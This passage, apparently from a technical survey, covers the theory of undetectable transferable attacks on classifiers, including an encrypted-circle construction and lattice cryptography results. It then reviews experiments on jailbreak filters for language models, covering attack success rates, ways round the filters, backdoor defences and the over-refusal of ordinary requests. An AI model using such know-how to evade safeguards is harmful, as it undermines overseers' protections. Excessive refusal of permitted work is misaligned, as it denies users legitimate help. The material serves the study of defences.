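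A mixture of all possible circuits would be far too large to build. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that a small random selection does almost as well, and that the number of circuits needed depends only on the logarithm of the total number. There are at most 2^(3M log M) circuits of size M, so a selection of order M log M is enough. Each has up to M gates, so together they take about M² gates, with some extra logarithmic factors. The party that carries out the scheme therefore needs roughly the square of the number of gates available to its opponent.

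If v is at least 19/24, there is a defence. The defender trains h, gives it to the attacker and runs its mixture on the batch that the attacker returns. The defender flags the batch if the mixture does, or if the mixture's labels differ from those of h on more than 3ε of the inputs. If h errs on more than 7ε of an unflagged batch, the mixture must be wrong on more than 4ε of it, because its labels differ from those of h on at most 3ε. The mixture then loses the game, which can't happen often when v is high.

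If v is below 19/24, the attacker's mixture produces batches that small defenders can't reliably answer or recognise. If some circuit of the large size N answers them well with probability at least 21/24, the batch works as a watermark for h. Otherwise the attacker can discard h and send the batch alone as a transferable attack.

### How weak the guarantees are

The theorem allows the defence to flag 11/24 of natural batches, or about 46%, and to miss the same share of harmful ones. Tossing a coin would make each error rate 1/2, which is only 1/24 higher.

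Cryptographers often strengthen a weak test by repeating it. If a defence flagged 11/24 of natural batches and 13/24 of harmful ones, several hundred independent batches would be enough to tell the two sources apart. But these probabilities are also taken over the random choice of P and f. The defence might work perfectly on some tasks and fail every time on others, in which case repetition wouldn't help.

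The other two guarantees are no stronger. A watermarked model need only be accurate with probability 10/24, and a copier may escape detection with probability 19/24. A transferable attack may fail against a given defender with probability 7/8.

The proof also establishes a weaker form of indistinguishability than the theorem states. The formal definition requires that no test achieve a gap above 19/48, or about 0.40. The proof shows only that no test wins the distinguishing game more than 19/24 of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.58. The theorem also refers to tests of size N, whereas the proof covers only tests of size M, because only circuits of that size take part in the game.

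Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that if a defence exists against an attacker with budget T, a budget of about T² is enough for it. An attacker with 10^12 operations would thus call for a defence with about 10^24 operations. However, the proof gives no practical way to find the defence, which is the best mixture in a game with too many possible circuits to list. They add that the failure of a defence with budget T² is evidence that the task admits a transferable attack. This evidence is weak, since the designers may have chosen the wrong circuit.

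### Why only efficient tests can be fooled

As with small perturbations, the model's errors statistically separate the inputs of a successful attack from natural inputs. Let E be the set of inputs that h gets wrong. A natural input falls in E with probability at most ε, while an input from a successful attack does so with probability greater than 2ε.

With ε = 0.01 and q = 1,600, a natural batch contains 16 inputs from E on average, and the chance of more than 32 is at most about 0.5%. A successful attack puts more than 32 in the batch. A defender who could recognise members of E could therefore detect the attack by counting them, and could also correct the answers. An attack can go undetected only if recognising members of E takes more computation than the defender has.

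Głuch and colleagues turn this into a theorem that transferable attacks require a form of cryptography. They compare the distributions of natural batches and the attacker's batches. An efficient party can sample from both, but no efficient test can tell them apart, because the attack is undetectable by definition. To show that the distributions are still far apart, they use a test that an efficient defender can't run. The test is to train a model, compare its answers on the batch with the true labels, and classify the batch as hostile if a fraction of more than 2ε are wrong.

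Suppose the learner reaches error ε with probability 0.9, and the attack succeeds against each defender with probability 0.9. With q = 16/ε, the test flags a natural batch as hostile at most 10.5% of the time (10% from failures of the learner and 0.5% from unlucky batches). It flags an attacker's batch at least 90% of the time. The total variation distance between the two kinds of batch is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.105 = 0.795. The published theorem gives only half this value, about 0.40, which is still far from zero.

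Goldreich had proved that pairs of distributions that are easy to sample, far apart and impossible to tell apart efficiently exist if and only if pseudorandom generators exist. Głuch and colleagues point out that this equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to their setting. A pseudorandom generator must produce its output from a short random seed, whereas the sampling here relies on a supply of labelled examples from P. The theorem does show that a strong transferable attack needs a task that contains a computationally hard problem, because such attacks would be impossible if efficient tests could separate every such pair of distributions.

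The theorem has no such consequence for weak attacks. With the constants from the three-way theorem, the attack succeeds with probability 1/8 and the learner with probability 47/48. The same calculation then shows only that the distance is at least about 0.10, while the definition lets a test achieve a gap of 0.40. Two distributions at a distance of 0.2 meet both conditions without any cryptography, because no test at all can achieve a gap above 0.2. So the third outcome of the three-way theorem doesn't by itself imply that a task contains a hard problem.

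### Points on an encrypted circle

Głuch and colleagues built a task from fully homomorphic encryption to show that strong transferable attacks can exist. The inputs are points on a circle. A hidden line through the centre divides the circle in half, and a point's label depends on which half it lies in. This class of rules has VC dimension 2, so it is very easy to learn.

Half of the natural inputs are ordinary points, chosen evenly around the circle. The other half are encryptions of such points, and the correct answer to an encrypted point is an encryption of its label. Everyone knows the public key, but neither the attacker nor the defender knows the secret key. Both can still answer encrypted inputs by learning the line from the unencrypted examples and running their classifier on the encrypted point.

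The attack works because a rough idea of where the line lies is enough to find the difficult points, whereas answering them correctly takes a precise one. With ε = 0.01, the sketch of the proof runs as follows:

1. The attacker reads on the order of 1/ε = 100 examples and learns where the line crosses the circle, to within about 1% of the circle.
2. It picks random points from short arcs around the two crossings. The arcs make up about 1% of the circle.
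3. For each input, it tosses a coin and sends either an encryption of one of these points or an ordinary unencrypted point from anywhere on the circle.

The defender can use more examples, on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000, with a small constant in front. Głuch and colleagues prove that a learner with K examples has an error above 1/(2K) with probability at least 97%. A defender with 500 examples is therefore very likely to be wrong on more than 0.1% of the circle. For a sensible learner, this part lies next to the line, inside the attacker's arcs. Since the arcs cover 1% of the circle, the defender errs on about 0.001/0.01 = 10% of the encrypted points. It gets almost all the unencrypted ones right, so its error over the whole attack is about 5%, or 5ε. That is well above the 2ε that the definition requires, and fifty times the defender's error on natural inputs.

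Without encryption the attack would be obvious, because about 800 points in a batch of 1,600 would fall in arcs that normally contain 1% of all points, instead of the expected 16. With encryption, no efficient test can tell a point near the line from any other, and the mix of encrypted and unencrypted inputs is the same as in a natural batch. The defender can compute whether an encrypted point lies near its estimate of the line, but the result is also encrypted, so the defender can't read it.

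The attack needs both the encrypted and the unencrypted halves of the natural distribution. If every input were encrypted, the attacker could still build an accurate classifier under encryption, but couldn't choose points close to the line because it wouldn't know where the line was. If no input were encrypted, the defender would see the points bunched around the line.

The defender could defeat this particular attack if it could answer with an encrypted "don't know" that it couldn't itself read. It would give this answer whenever a point lay between its nearest examples on either side of the line. It would refuse about 1% of natural inputs and make no errors, and whoever held the secret key could read the refusals. The limit on refusals derived earlier wouldn't apply, because its derivation requires that the defender can read its own refusals. The definitions of Głuch and colleagues don't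 include such an answer. Their defender must label each input, and any signs of an attack that it looks for must be readable without the key.

### Limits of the example

The value ε = 0.01 is useful for the arithmetic but far outside the range of the formal theorem. The theorem's attacker reads 900/ε examples and has size 1,000/ε^1.3, and the attack holds against defenders of size up to 1/(100ε²). At ε = 0.01, the attacker's size is about 400,000 and the defender's is at most 100. The attacker is smaller than the largest such defender only when ε is below about 7 × 10^−8.

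The proof also requires that a ciphertext have at most 1/ε^0.2 bits. Even a ciphertext of 1,000 bits, much shorter than those of real homomorphic systems, requires an ε of 10^−15 or less. When ε is 10^−15, the attacker needs about 3 × 10^22 gates and can fool defenders with up to 10^28 gates. The theorem shows that such attacks are possible in principle and that the attacker can be much smaller than the defenders it fools, but it doesn't estimate the risk to any existing classifier.

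The example also lies outside the three-way theorem, which covers classification tasks, where each input has a single correct label. Here an encrypted input has many correct answers, because encryption is randomized and the label "positive" has many valid ciphertexts. Checking an answer requires the secret key. Głuch and colleagues acknowledge the difference and compare the task to generating text or images, where many outputs can be right. Their example therefore doesn't prove that the theorem needs its third outcome.

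### Tasks that always have a defence

Głuch and colleagues prove that every task of finite VC dimension d has a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. They start from the guarantee for Rejectron, but their defender must flag whole batches instead of refusing single inputs.

A conversion shows why this is plausible. The defender runs Rejectron on the batch and flags the batch if Rejectron refuses more than 3ε of it. With enough data, Rejectron refuses few natural inputs, so the defender rarely flags natural batches. If the defender doesn't flag an attacker's batch, h can be wrong on at most 4ε of it, which includes the 3ε that Rejectron may have refused and the ε of wrong answers that it may have accepted. This is within the 7ε that the definition allows. The attacker's computing power makes no difference, because the limit on wrong answers holds for every batch.

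Some tasks of finite VC dimension d also have a watermark. The owner needs a circuit of size about d/ε, but the watermark holds only against copiers of size up to d/100. A copier that small can't read d examples, so it can't learn the task for itself.

In the informal statement of the result, the defender's size is polynomial in d and 1/ε. A finite d limits the number of examples a learner needs, but not the time needed to find a rule that fits them. The size bound can therefore hold only if that search is fast or something else performs it, such as the oracle in Rejectron.

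Decryption shows how much difference computing time can make. Suppose each rule decrypts the input with a secret 1,000-bit key and returns the first bit of the message. There are at most 2^1000 such rules. Labelling 1,001 inputs in every possible way would take 2^1001 rules, so the VC dimension is at most 1,000. A defender with unlimited time could find an accurate rule from tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but finding it would amount to breaking the encryption. A finite VC dimension therefore rules out undetectable attacks against a defender who can complete the search, but not against every efficient defender.

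Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, found a similar divide for backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. According to Głuch and colleagues, the paper shows that a defender with unlimited time can protect any class of rules that is learnable from a limited number of examples, but that under cryptographic assumptions no efficient defender can protect the class of rules that small circuits compute. The two settings are not directly comparable, because in the backdoor setting the attacker chooses the distribution and the trigger is chosen at random, whereas in a transferable attack the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the inputs.

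### The lattice results of November 2026

The encrypted circle is secure only if the encryption is. Głuch and colleagues use a scheme whose security depends on an assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can estimate the shortest distance between grid points for every lattice, even to within a very large factor. The encryption itself uses a related problem, learning with errors (LWE), which is to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations that each contain a small random error.

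Many practical systems use structured versions of LWE called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The coefficients of their equations follow a pattern from polynomial arithmetic, which makes keys shorter and computation faster. The pattern might also help someone break the encryption.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it. Two weeks earlier, it had briefed several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. The running time is g^O(log g) for polynomials of degree g and a fixed number of structured components (the rank).

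When g rises from 256 to 32,768, g^(log₂ g) rises from 2^64 to 2^225, so the exponent grows by a factor of 3.5. If the running time were exponential in g, the exponent would grow by a factor of 128. These figures ignore the constants, which are enormous. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US encryption and signature standards built on structured lattices.

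Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently still does. He wrote this before Anthropic released the paper. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The effect on encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether someone can reduce this dependence on the rank.

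The theorem about the encrypted circle is unaffected because its scheme relies on general lattices, which lack the extra structure. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on general lattices, and CIRG considers its other results meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. They need larger keys, which is a practical drawback but does not affect a proof that such a task exists.

Homomorphic encryption is more exposed in practice. Most software for it uses Ring-LWE, which has rank 1, with degrees from several thousand to tens of thousands. The new algorithm has a greater advantage when the degree is large and the rank is small. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and increase the rank for more security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives 1,024 as the largest degree in the standardized schemes and describes the degrees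 at which the attack becomes worthwhile as extremely large. Neither he nor CIRG estimates how much computation an attack on homomorphic encryption would take, so it isn't known how close its degrees come to that range.

The encryption hides the attack in this setting, so a defender who could break it would see the points bunched around the line. But the defenders in the theorem are ordinary Boolean circuits, and the new algorithm needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no improvement in classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, structured or not. An encrypted-circle task built on Ring-LWE would therefore still hide the attack from classical defenders, though perhaps not from a future defender with a quantum computer.

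In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) uses the algorithm from that refutation to attack structured LWE on classical computers, and extends the method to general lattices. ChatGPT wrote the draft at Smart's prompting. The attack's running time is slightly below exponential but far above polynomial. The security assumption behind the encrypted circle excludes only polynomial-time attacks, so it still stands.

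The draft also finds no realistic size at which the method would beat existing attacks. This is because, as Szeider explains in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

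## 2020 to 2026: Experiments on refusal and extra computation

Few experiments have directly tested the theorems on refusal. Goldwasser and colleagues ran two small ones alongside their proofs, and a later group turned Rejectron's search into a test for changed data. Most of the recent measurements come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. They cover how many ordinary requests a defence refuses and how many attacks get past it, though they weren't designed to test a theorem.

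### Repeated mistakes and capital letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). They built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. For the rest of the first set, an attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel slightly brighter or darker. The rest of the second set was capitals of the same eight letters.

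The near-copies carry out the repetition attack, which should defeat any defender who chooses the accepted set S before seeing the test inputs. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns what to refuse from the training data alone, is such a defender:

| Test inputs | Refused | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters only | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half repeated mistakes | 24.04% | 76.78% |

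SelectiveNet handled the capitals, which look different from anything in its training data, but it refused the set with repeated mistakes only three percentage points more often than natural letters. The error rate of 76.78% probably covers only the attacker's half of the set, because wrong answers could make up at most about 66% of the answers given if the natural half were included.

The simplified URejectron uses the test set to train a model that tells training images from test images. It then refuses to classify the images that the model most confidently places in the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with a random forest and with a small neural network, and plotted how errors on Q fall as refusals on P rise. With a suitable threshold, the error and refusal rates were both low on both test sets.

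This supports the claim that a defender needs the batch, but the attack was easy to spot because its 24,000 images formed eight tight clusters, which a flexible model can learn to recognise. Spreading the same number of errors over many different images would have tested the defence harder.

### Detecting a change from ten inputs

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. One obstacle was the size of Rejectron's artificial dataset, which repeats each of the n training examples n + 1 times, giving about 2.5 billion examples for 50,000 images. They used weights instead of repeating examples. Agreement on a training example counts as 1, and disagreement on one of the m test inputs counts as 1/(m + 1), so all the test inputs together count for less than one training example.

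Overfitting is a deeper problem. A large network can often fit the training data and still disagree with the original model on almost any other inputs, including natural ones. Rejectron would then refuse nearly everything. Its theorem doesn't exclude this, because the bound guarantees nothing once d is as large as n.

Their test, the Detectron, therefore compares the disagreement on test inputs with the disagreement on natural ones:

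1. Train up to five models that agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the test inputs. Each new model works on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed.
2. Repeat this 100 times with fresh natural inputs in place of the test inputs, using sets of the same size.
3. Flag the test inputs if the models disagree on more of them than they do in 95% of the natural sets.

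This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A variant compares the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction for each input, and usually detects more. The table gives its detection rates on three kinds of natural change, beside the highest rate among seven other methods at each sample size.

| Change in the data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs collected anew | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
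| | Best other | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best other | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best other | 15% | 51% | 98% |

One of the other methods trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, as the simplified URejectron does. On the photographs, it flagged a change only 4% of the time even with 50 inputs, no better than its false-alarm rate. So at these sample sizes, Rejectron's search for disagreement detects changes that the simpler comparison misses.

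The guarantee for Rejectron doesn't carry over to the Detectron, which flags a whole batch without identifying which inputs to refuse. Ginsberg and colleagues also have to stop training early, because models trained for too long disagree on everything, which removes the difference between the two kinds of set. Nobody chose the test inputs to evade detection. In one trial, the Detectron quickly flagged photographs of darker-skinned people when the deployed model had seen only light-skinned celebrities. The detection was correct, but a developer who responded by withholding the model from those people would cause the harm that Goldwasser and colleagues warned about.

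### Filters on language models

A language model usually has to respond before a batch of conversations can be collected, so its filters check each conversation separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with two filters that defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One filter examines the user's request, and the other examines the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway.

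The researchers first built a prototype for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid outsiders to attack it. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this. The attackers knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers counted as successes, so they could adapt. None of the attacks in their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model gives. On a sample of their prompts, the two classifiers cut the success rate from 14% to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

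An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5% on a set built with techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of topics, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

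These results are far better than the earlier inequality allows for an attack that is hard to distinguish from natural inputs. If γ = 0.01, a filter that refuses 0.38% of natural inputs can refuse at most 2.38% of such an attack. The improved classifiers stopped at least 81% of the attempts, so the two refusal rates differed by about 0.8, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.4. The classifiers could stop so many attempts while refusing few natural inputs only because the attempts were easy to recognise. Larger classifiers caught more of them at the same false-alarm rate, which fits the idea that larger tests can detect attacks that smaller ones miss.

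*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Such proofs rely on models constructed for the purpose, as the encrypted circle was, and nobody knows whether the models people use have the necessary structure.

### Fewer refusals and rarer successes

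Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared Sharma and colleagues' two-filter design with three successors. They counted "high-risk" jailbreaks, those that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost |
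|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| One filter for both together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, so running it takes almost no extra computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, which refused roughly one in 110 of those exchanges. The probe can raise this many false alarms because each one adds some computation but does not itself cause a refusal. On a service with 1,000,000 ordinary exchanges a day, the full system would refuse 500 (0.05%), compared with 440,000 for the prototype.

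The drop in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. The jailbreak figures count successful strategies per attempt, and most attempts are failed steps towards a strategy, so 1 in 198,000 isn't the share of attacks that the system misses. The numbers of successes are also small. Even if the last system were exactly as vulnerable as the oldest, 198,000 independent attempts would produce at most one success about 12% of the time.

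A long search that finds no attack does not establish soundness, which has to hold for every attacker within a budget. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions in near-full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also reports that participants in a reward programme for its first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

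Attacks that evade the filters also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the kind that got past the oldest system to graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. In the theorems, an attack either succeeds or fails, regardless of how useful the resulting answer is. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

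### Refusals at a larger scale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model answers it instead. According to The Hacker News (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions. The figure includes correctly flagged requests, so the share of harmless sessions affected is lower.

SC Media reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when the tests made no attempt to evade them. An automated attacker that had 400 turns, and could go back and retry when blocked, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Carlini and Wagner had asked for attackers who adapt because fixed tests can miss such failures. Here, a fixed set of requests would have shown a miss rate of zero. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and said it had seen no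 successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

The two rates don't form a single trade-off, because the 5% covers fallbacks for every reason, while the 5.4% concerns only cybersecurity. We can also learn little about particular groups of users from an average over all sessions. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The completeness guarantee can likewise hold when a lender refuses one small group of applicants, as in the earlier example.

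Tests by outsiders show how much P matters. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder anyway, but the difference suggests that a fallback harms the user much less than a plain refusal would. In Kalai and Kanade's terms, a fallback lowers c, the penalty for refusing, so it becomes reasonable to refuse more often.

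In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A filter can reduce fallbacks by separating harmful from harmless requests better or by letting more of both through. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the cybersecurity filters in similarly general terms. It says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its filters still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

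Developers can also improve filters against one attack at a time. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity filters, Anthropic trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% applies to one known distribution Q, like the detection rates that Grosse and colleagues measured on attacks their model had trained on, and does not measure how often the filter would miss a new technique.

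### When the request is the same

Professional security testers break into systems with permission, and they need the same help from a model as criminals do. Anthropic says the difference in such cases is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Fable 5's filters are meant to block these requests from everyone, so refusing an authorised tester is not a filter error.

If testers and criminals send requests with exactly the same distribution, γ is 0 and a filter refuses the same share of each group's requests. Unlike in the case of the encrypted circle, more computation can't help the filter distinguish the two groups. The defender needs information beyond the requests themselves, and Anthropic uses verification programmes that give approved professionals access with looser filters. The main theorems on PQ learning don't cover this case, because they assume that the input alone determines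 the correct label.

Where harmful and harmless requests do differ, Anthropic sets its filters to refuse some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". A wider margin means more refusals on P but fewer missed attacks. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. It also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, which might reveal a successful jailbreak that someone uses repeatedly. This resembles the daily run of Rejectron that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for image filters.

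### Computation after the input arrives

A defender can also use more computation on an input after it arrives, an approach known as active defence. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce and colleagues (2022) re-tested early defences of this kind, which adjust the input or the image classifier before it answers. None was significantly more robust than a good classifier without the extra step, and some were less robust than the model they started from.

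Language models that reason before they answer gave better results. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what form an attack would take. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. In some important cases, more reasoning didn't help.

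The theory predicts this direction, since an attack that works against defenders of one size may fail against larger ones, as it does on the encrypted circle. But the theorems compare the defender's budget with the attacker's. An experiment that lengthens the reasoning but uses only known attacks can't show what an attacker with a larger budget would achieve, or whether the defender would need a quadratically larger budget to stop it.

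Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. The earlier work had assumed that the attacker can't see the model's reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that when the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

One reason may be that longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, 100 steps contain it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time, even if the final answer is always safe. Hiding the steps removes this risk only while they stay hidden. Wu and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to extract them, and that a model that uses tools while reasoning can be vulnerable before it answers.
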